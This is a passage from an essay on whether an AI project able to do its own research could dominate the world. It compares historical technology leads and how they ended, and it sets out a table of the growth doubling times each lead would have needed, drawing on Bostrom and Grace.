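No earlier project had a product that could do all of its research, so the historical record is almost no evidence on whether such a product would let one project dominate the world. We would expect to find no examples either way. The record does count heavily against the broader idea that a project will take off once it is promising, well funded and able to use its own products, since Engelbart, the Bell System and the Manhattan Project each had some of these advantages. Grace makes essentially this complaint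 about Bostrom's chapter, arguing that the parts of the argument that would apply equally to other technologies have already had many chances to come true.

Being new doesn't make a mechanism likely to work, either. Anyone who expects AI to break the pattern has to rely on the strength of AI's feedback loop, and the evidence for that comes from AI research rather than history.

History is much more informative about how leads end. People left Engelbart's laboratory for Xerox, Slater took his designs to America, Bell sold licences, and Soviet agents stole the plans for the bomb. AI would make some of these leaks less likely, because a program can't leave for a competitor. Other leaks could be much worse. Slater had to rebuild English machines from memory, but a thief who copied an AI's files would have everything that did the research and would need only the computers to run it.

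We can also use the earlier formula for copying to compare the size of past leads. The last column shows how fast output would have to double for each lead to make the leader 100 times as large as the follower.

| Lead | Length | Doubling time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Britain over Belgium in industry, around 1860 | 28 years | 4.2 years |
| Engelbart's demonstration before the Macintosh | 16 years | 2.4 years |
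| American atomic monopoly | 4 years | 7 months |
| Best AI models over the best downloadable ones, 2025–26 | 4 months | 18 days |

Past leaders stayed ahead of their rivals for far longer than AI companies seem to, but their economies grew too slowly to dominate world production in that time. AI might make both growth and copying much faster, which would help a leader only if growth sped up more than copying did.

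The change from farming to industry gives a rough idea of whether copying keeps up with growth. Farming took about 2,500 years to spread from Greece to Britain. Industry took about 100 years to spread from one edge of Europe to the other, since Russia in 1913 had about the same industrial output per person as Britain a century earlier. By these figures, copying became about 25 times as fast, while growth became about 60 times as fast. A single comparison between such different things is weak evidence, but it suggests that if growth sped up again, copying would also speed up, though by somewhat less. That would make a lead of a given number of doublings easier to get than it was for Britain.
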